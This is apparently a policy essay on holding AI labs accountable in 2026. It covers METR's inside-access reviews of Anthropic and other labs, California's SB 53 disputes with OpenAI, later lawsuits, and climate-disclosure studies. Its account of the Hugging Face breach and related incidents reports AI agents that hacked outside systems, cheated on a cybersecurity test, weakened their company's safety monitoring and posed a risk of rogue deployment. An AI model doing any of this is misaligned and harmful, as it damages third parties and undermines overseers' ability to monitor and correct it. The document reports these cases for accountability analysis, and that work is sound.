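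Written policies still have some value. AIWI could find the gaps in OpenAI's first policy only because OpenAI had published it, and an employee who faces retaliation can point to a written promise. But AIWI itself says publication does not guarantee protection. It calls a public policy "Level 1" and asks companies to move to "Level 2" by publishing results, such as how many reports staff made, how many were anonymous, and how many of those who reported later left the company. No AI lab had done this when the campaign began, and the institute gave every company zero for measuring such results in 2026.

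Scorers can also examine a model instead of a document. Part of the institute's "current harms" grade comes from tests of how models behave. A company cannot pass these tests by rewriting a policy, although it can train a model to do well on a known test. Stein-Perlman moved from counting safety practices towards checking whether companies' evidence supported their claims. One of his last posts, listed on *AI Lab Watch*, is titled "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims". Checking evidence takes expert judgement and much more work than noting whether a report exists, so it is harder to repeat for nine companies twice a year.

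A survey question can still reveal more than a company's formal documents if it asks what happened to a particular model. The institute's 2026 survey had three questions about how companies use new models internally before release. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing fitted in with that use, saying that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". In response, the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins, while the companies that did not give the same information avoided that criticism.

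## Outside reviewers who check a company's safety claims, 2026

Scorecards depend on what companies publish or choose to say in a survey. In 2026, several labs also let outside reviewers read internal documents and test unreleased models. METR, a Californian non-profit that had already tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI, did most of this work. Under terms the companies had agreed to, it learned things that no one could have found out by writing to them.

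### What inside access reveals

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that calling the result roughly two would have told readers more.

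In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so nobody could have faulted it from outside, but whether the models had crossed the threshold affects how close the company was to danger.

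A company may also discover incidents it had missed when it prepares material for a reviewer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If someone had asked Anthropic in early August whether there were more incidents, the company could have answered in good faith that it knew of none, even though a fourth had occurred.

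METR also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, and OpenAI has since widened that monitoring, according to the company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

### The report on four companies

METR's broadest exercise ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their systems were improving.

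METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing or permitting it. METR examined the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

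No letter or questionnaire had produced a finding like this, and the four companies had no right to approve the report. But METR itself said that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and gave its reasons in unusual detail:

- A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had left.
- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted this only where it judged the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
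- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR said that it depends on good working relationships with the labs, and that this affected both the design and its decisions about which redactions to resist. It still stood by its conclusions.

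The right to withdraw silently is the most serious of these weaknesses. METR wrote a private report for each company before asking what it could publish, so a company that disliked its report could have withdrawn, leaving the public with a report on only the others. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company did this. The omitted claims worry me less than they might worry a campaigner, because a reviewer ought to leave out claims it cannot defend.

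 The scorecards compared companies without seeing inside them, whereas METR saw inside four companies and avoided comparing them.

### The terms for reviewing Anthropic

Anthropic loosened its terms for outside reviewers during the autumn. For the first of two reviews of its August report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, as Amodei had promised in September. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

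| | Four-company pilot | Anthropic misalignment review, October | Anthropic research speed-up review, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Internal models and non-public information | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | The private Risk Report and extensive other data |
| Company's power over publication | None over the joint report, but it could withdraw silently | Full veto | Redaction of non-public information |
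| What METR could tell readers about redactions | Noted only those it thought highly relevant | Stated that there were none | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them |

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything its evaluators see, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR must also keep such material secret, and it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). A reviewer may therefore know of a problem that it cannot describe. The right to say that a redaction affected its findings at least lets it warn readers that something is missing.

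### The claim that misalignment risk was low

Anthropic's 186-page August report covers February to July 2026. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which models act on goals nobody intended, from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case as a chain of claims. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. The misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour. If something did go wrong, safeguards would probably limit the damage, although Anthropic calls this only "somewhat likely" for severe misalignment that its tests had missed.

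Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

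The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic's conclusion is much less reassuring than it sounds. The conclusion rests partly on the models' limited capability, and Anthropic is working harder to remove that support than any other. The review did not endorse Anthropic's safeguards, and its verdict on July's models is weak evidence about their successors.

After reading examples that Anthropic had included only in the internal version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true.

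Anthropic commented on the review before publication. METR made minor changes to the wording and methodology in response, but says it changed none of its conclusions.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because there were no public reports of the model automating a key field. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version of its report, and prepared a second review to match the corrected version.

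### How independent METR is

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to refuse the audit.

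Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR mostly meets this standard. It takes no payment for its assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models, partly for its own research and engineering. This access is a modest form of operational dependence.

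METR's two split verdicts on Anthropic are evidence that it is willing to criticise a company it works with. But Gyges is right about authority, because a bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas METR can only publish its findings or announce that a company has shut it out. Anthropic announced the arrangement, so ending it would at least attract attention, which was not true of the four-company pilot.

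Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that most of the labs' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify. She says reviewers should therefore spend their time producing new evidence, and publish as much of it as they can along with their verdict. Rival labs could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could see whether the reviewer had done a competent job or been too lenient with the company.

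METR's Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard. It described METR's methods but left out the instructions METR gave the AI models used for the analysis. METR's later work on Anthropic's research speed-up did less well, according to Brinsa, who complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence.

### How OpenAI disclosed its agents' incidents

OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They did this to cheat on a cybersecurity test, as OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) summarises. OpenAI had little chance of keeping the breach secret, because the victim was another company with its own reasons to disclose it.

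Five weeks later, on 26 August, OpenAI published a fuller account in a technical report, and independent firms published their own reports, although Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that some matters remained undisclosed. The agents had also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account on another service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before the security alert of 27 June. OpenAI therefore had warning signs about two months before it first told the public about the breach.

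Outsiders did force the next disclosure, when a press report in early September exposed an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. Representative Pat Ryan had written to OpenAI with Casar after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported that Ryan said the company had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. No American law required OpenAI to file such a report.

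According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI replied that it had considered the wiki case similar to misbehaviour it had already published. It also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases, that its own disclosure practices "need to expand", and that it was working on a framework. The lack of a standard is a fair excuse for not publishing every odd thing a model does in testing, but a poor one when the agents have interfered with somebody else's website, because the owner needs to know even if the company has published similar examples.

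The Australian government waited longer, learning only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI had said after the wiki report that it was still notifying parties its models had affected "in less significant ways", which suggests that it had ranked the cases by severity and was notifying those most seriously affected first.

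Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Most therefore appeared three and a half to five and a half months after the event. The press report about the wiki very likely sped up disclosure, since OpenAI responded to it by promising to disclose more. The company deserves more credit for describing two recent cases, on 20 October, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been affected, so it could more easily have stayed silent.

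OpenAI's disclosures also put pressure on its rivals. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta made similar admissions afterwards. Legislators also heard from someone outside these companies when METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September about what reviewers had observed (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026).

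### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

The day after Painter's testimony, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside safety group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, and the company responded the next day.

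After firing three AI safety researchers, OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say which policies the researchers had broken, or how.

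Korbak, Wang and Balesni give differing accounts in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job, as Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and kept his managers informed. Wang's case did not involve reviewers, according to the letter. It says she had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it, and accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes.

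The three deny leaking to the press. Balesni went further than the letter, writing that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI has not published evidence for its account, and the researchers cannot prove theirs without documents the company holds.

OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say staff were working out the rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Both may be partly right, since a company can have a clear general rule about confidential information but no clear rule about what to tell a reviewer it has invited in. OpenAI could settle the disagreement fairly easily by publishing the relevant policy, with its date, without discussing any individual.

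For now, employees who deal with reviewers have good reason to be cautious. METR's agreements with companies cover what METR may see and publish, but they don't necessarily protect the person who answers its questions. An employee who is unsure may send every reply through a lawyer, or leave out a remark that would have helped a reviewer see where to look, and METR would not know what it had missed. Access to internal systems reduces this problem because evaluators can look for themselves, but they still need staff to explain what they find.

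Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked the company not to use their dismissal as a pretext for reducing reviewers' access, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

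## Laws that make the published answer binding

METR can publish what it finds inside a lab, but it cannot penalise the lab for breaking a promise. Some legislatures have given public officials that power. Their laws let a company choose most of its own safety rules, but require it to publish them in a safety framework and allow financial penalties if it departs from the framework or misdescribes what it does.

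California's SB 53 was the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, as Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, explains. Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. Under the text in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must:

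1. write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally;
2. review the framework every year, and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days;
3. publish a report no later than the release of each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in them;
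4. send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
5. make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Companies may black out trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

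The third duty sets the deadline that Google's critics could not find in the Seoul commitments. SB 53 also defines deployment, as the British parliamentarians had asked Google to do. A company deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Calling a model "experimental" would therefore not excuse a company that let the whole public use it. Releases to selected partners, such as Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon, are harder to classify because the partners may be using the model, evaluating it or both.

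Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law recognises four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, death or injury from losing control of a model, and catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The public cannot see the reports, though the office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

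The law's whistleblower protection addresses one complaint in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, that existing law focused on illegal acts. An employee can now report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version covered employees and contractors generally, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrowing to late amendments. The law protects only reports to officials and certain people inside the company, so an employee who talks to a journalist or an outside reviewer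 such as METR cannot rely on it.

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI expected to spend that much on computing roughly every ten minutes in 2026. A fine would hurt mainly because it would be an official finding that the company had broken its word.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test came within six weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had omitted one set of those safeguards.

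These safeguards are meant to catch a misaligned model, such as one that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires them for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that this wording was "ambiguous". It had said in the system card that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods.

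| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cybersecurity risk | High cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy |
| Whether the model met the condition | Yes, since OpenAI treated it as High | No, since OpenAI's tests and experts found no long-range autonomy |
| Main difficulty | OpenAI says it meant something narrower | The qualification appears in a document published with the model |

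Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also said OpenAI could not prove that its new model lacked autonomy when an older model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. Both groups were in dispute with OpenAI, which had subpoenaed them the previous year, but their argument depends on OpenAI's documents rather than their own credibility.

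The critics have the better case on the wording, because OpenAI could have said in the framework that both conditions were required. If it had not always meant to require both, it changed a binding rule, and SB 53 requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new version with its reasons. A sentence in a system card is a poor substitute, because a reader who checks the framework would still find the old rule. OpenAI could answer that it only clarified the rule, and a court might accept that.

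Even on OpenAI's reading, outsiders cannot check the result. The company acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies and its own experts' judgement. The framework could instead have required the safeguards for any model that is High in cybersecurity and completes half the tasks in a named test that take a skilled person eight hours. The Midas Project could then have settled the dispute quickly by comparing a published score with a published threshold.

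In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safety experts questioned the company's compliance with the same safeguard again, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### The missing risk tiers

A second allegation involves a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. It commits the company to assessing each new model in four categories (cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning a risk tier from one to three in each. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without giving a tier for any of them.

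OpenAI said it was confident it was complying. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. That is a substitute answer, because OpenAI did not say whether anyone had assigned the tiers. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework also has no assessment for loss of control.

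This allegation is stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it does not depend on how an ambiguous phrase is interpreted. If OpenAI did not assign the tiers, it seems to have departed from its framework. If it assigned them but did not disclose them, the remaining question is whether its system cards summarised its risk assessments as fully as the law requires.

### What the authorities have done

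In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There is no public sign that it has penalised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing tiers.

The breach at Hugging Face showed how narrowly SB 53 defines an incident. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack, according to KQED. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover it. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The category for models that deceive their developers comes closest, but it requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake.

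When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he therefore had reason to use the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. But his argument is much like the one behind SB 53. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI gave misleading assurances about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. A company can therefore face a lawsuit over a safety promise even if no AI law makes the promise binding.

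Bonta's subpoenas also led OpenAI to admit, according to the complaint, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, compared with the 19 cases it had published by mid-October. Bonta still accuses the company of stonewalling. The complaint describes what OpenAI handed over as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

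Three days before Bonta, Public Citizen and three other campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same unfair competition law. Private groups can sometimes sue under that law, but these groups could not have sued under SB 53.

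### Whether liability makes companies promise less

A company that can be penalized for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. SB 53 does little to prevent this. A framework must cover the ten topics, but the law sets no minimum standard for what a company says about most of them. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

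Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Liability under the law is not a good explanation, although the timing fits. Anthropic blamed competition, and it already had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law.

OpenAI now also has one document to comply with the law and another that it calls the foundation of its approach. Such a split lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in the document it considers voluntary. Some legal risk remains, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it says it.

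OpenAI's legal document, however, promises more than its voluntary one in at least one respect, because it adds loss of control. The legal document's four categories are the ones the EU's code of practice requires signatories to consider, so regulation seems to have widened what OpenAI promised on paper. Two companies and less than a year of experience don't provide enough evidence to say which effect is larger.

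### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely, and both take effect at the start of 2027. All three combine published frameworks with incident reports, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them.

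New York allows only 72 hours for those reports, much less than California, and assigns an office in its financial regulator to assess developers. Illinois has gone furthest in checking on developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

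The European Union requires developers to disclose more to officials and less to the public than California does. Under its AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following a voluntary code of practice. The Act's duties apply whether or not they sign, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

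| | What the public sees | What goes to officials | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; risk summary with each new model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Attorney general, after a suspected breach |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | State office that assesses developers; attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework | Incident reports | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
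| EU code of practice | Summaries, where necessary to deal with the risk | Full framework, full report on each model, reports of serious incidents | The EU's AI Office; outside evaluators in most cases |

A campaigner in California can compare a company's framework with its model reports, as the Midas Project did, but no official there has routinely seen the evidence behind either. The EU's AI Office sees far more of this evidence, but outsiders have to trust it to act. The European Commission would not say when OpenAI had reported the German wiki incident.

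The code also goes further than SB 53 on when a company must stop. Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under their own criteria. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses its risk assessments in deciding whether to release a model, but it does not require the strongest of the Seoul commitments, a promise not to proceed under certain conditions.

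### The White House Accord

The federal government has preferred an agreement with AI companies over a law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch of the Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The six signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

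The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for board reviews. As of 6 December, none of these deadlines had arrived. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

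Under the accord, the companies are supposed to have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but it will be much harder for them to learn what the auditor is allowed to see and whether anyone acts on its findings.

### Where the laws came from

The California law grew directly out of voluntary promises. The legislature found that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was inconsistent and insufficient to protect the public. Legislators could require a framework partly because the largest labs had shown that they could write one. This supports Karnofsky's 2023 hope that voluntary policies would make regulation easier to pass, although the law is much weaker than the regulation he wanted.

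Campaigners were also directly involved in the bill. The committee's analysis lists Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as its sponsors, meaning the groups that promoted it. A report by experts whom Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047 gave the sponsors further support. There is little evidence that any particular open letter or scorecard shaped the text.

To address opponents' concerns, legislators removed the bill's independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The higher threshold helped smaller companies, and removing the audits helped the leading labs because it left the public comparing one company document with another. *California's AI Safety Law Beats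 New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The Assembly then passed the bill by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The companies' main public objection was duplication. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) urged Newsom to avoid state requirements that repeated or contradicted those of other democracies, and noted that it had just announced it would sign the EU code. It proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The worry about conflicting rules is reasonable, since a company that must describe the same tests differently for four governments learns nothing about safety from the extra work. But the proposal would have taken away most of what Californians gained, because under the EU code companies send the full documents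 to officials in Brussels. SB 53 includes only a narrow version of the idea, which lets the state accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules.

Meta refused to sign the EU code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The law required little that Anthropic was not already doing, and it bound competitors that published less.

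OpenAI later changed its position and asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company was by then subject to the law and faced two more state laws within months, so stricter rules would have been less of a burden than in 2025, and they would also have applied to its rivals.

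## What studies of other industries found about public pressure

Outsiders cannot tell which of several pressures led OpenAI to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It would help to compare OpenAI with similar companies that faced only one of these pressures, but there aren't any. There are only about half a dozen leading AI labs, and the same campaigners, reporters and legislators press nearly all of them at once.

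Researchers who study climate campaigns can compare hundreds of companies. In any one year, some receive a demand and others don't, so researchers can check whether the companies that received one change more. These studies give a rough idea of how much public pressure achieves on average, and whether it affects companies' conduct as well as their publications, but they can't explain why Google published a particular model card.

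### Shareholder resolutions and climate disclosure

Shareholders in American companies can put a resolution to a vote at the annual meeting, though the result usually doesn't bind the company. Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, tested whether such resolutions, and threats of regulation, lead companies to disclose their climate strategies. They found that a company was more likely to disclose if shareholders had filed a resolution against it or against another company in its industry. Threats of state regulation against the company's industry also made disclosure more likely, as did regulation aimed at other industries.

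Dow Chemical, Exxon Mobil and Monsanto fit the pattern. Conner lists them among the companies that received environmental resolutions between 2004 and 2006, and they shared data with the Carbon Disclosure Project in 2006 and 2007. The project, a London non-profit now called CDP, sends large companies a questionnaire about climate change.

Pressure on one company can also affect companies that nobody targeted, which complicates any comparison between AI labs. Suppose a letter campaign against Google leads both Google and Anthropic to publish their model cards sooner, Anthropic because it would rather not be next. Comparing the two companies would then hide the campaign's success, because the lab that received no letter made the same change as the one that did.

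Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021), in *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*, measured how much shareholder proposals directly increased disclosure. They followed 265 large American companies from 2010 to 2016 and counted how many of three kinds of climate risk each one reported to CDP: risks from regulation, physical risks such as floods, and others such as damage to reputation. Companies reported 2.2 kinds on average. In the year after an environmental proposal, a company reported about 0.1 more, an increase of 4.6% to 4.7%, or about one more kind of risk for every ten proposals.

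That estimate could be misleading if shareholders tend to choose companies that are about to disclose anyway. Flammer and colleagues therefore looked at waves, in which one investor sends the same proposal to at least five companies in a season and so probably isn't reacting to the circumstances of any one of them. The estimated effect in these waves was more than three times as large, at 15% to 16%, but less precise. The method is good but doesn't fully rule out selection, because the investor still chooses which companies receive the proposal.

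Managers responded even though most shareholders had usually voted against the proposals. In earlier work, Flammer found that proposals on social and environmental matters won 13.5% of the vote on average. The request itself therefore seems to have some influence, perhaps because it draws managers' attention to the subject or makes them worry that large investors will sell. The effect was clearest for requests from institutions that hold their shares for a long time. Flammer and colleagues found no clear effect for requests from individuals and short-term investors, but the differences between the groups were too uncertain to show that one kind of investor gets better results than another.

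Investors seem to have welcomed the disclosures. Over the 21 days around each one, the company's shares did about 1.2% better than expected from the market's movements. This is some evidence against the worry that admitting to a risk hurts a company, although these companies also described how they were managing the risk.

The study has the same weakness as the AI scorecards. A company gets credit for reporting a kind of risk, but the count does not show whether the company has done anything about that risk.

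### Whether disclosure changes conduct

The best evidence that public pressure can change what companies do comes from a British law. Since 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a major stock exchange have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The law does not require them to emit less. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in the European Union, from 2009 to 2018. After the law took effect, the British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their profit margins did not change significantly.

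This result is striking because most of the information was already public. Under the EU's emissions trading system, every large factory had to report its emissions to an open register, but finding a company's total meant working out which factories it owned and adding up their figures. The law put the total in a prominent place. Downar and colleagues suggest that this worked through public shaming, because customers, employees and investors could now see the total and managers expected them to care.

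Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, studied the same law and found a reduction of about 16%, twice what Downar and colleagues found. Differences in the data may explain much of the gap. Jouvenot and Krueger used outside estimates and figures that companies had volunteered to CDP. The lower figure is safer because Downar and colleagues used emissions that accredited verifiers had checked under the trading system, both before and after the law.

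Even so, 24 companies is a small group, and the estimate has other limits:

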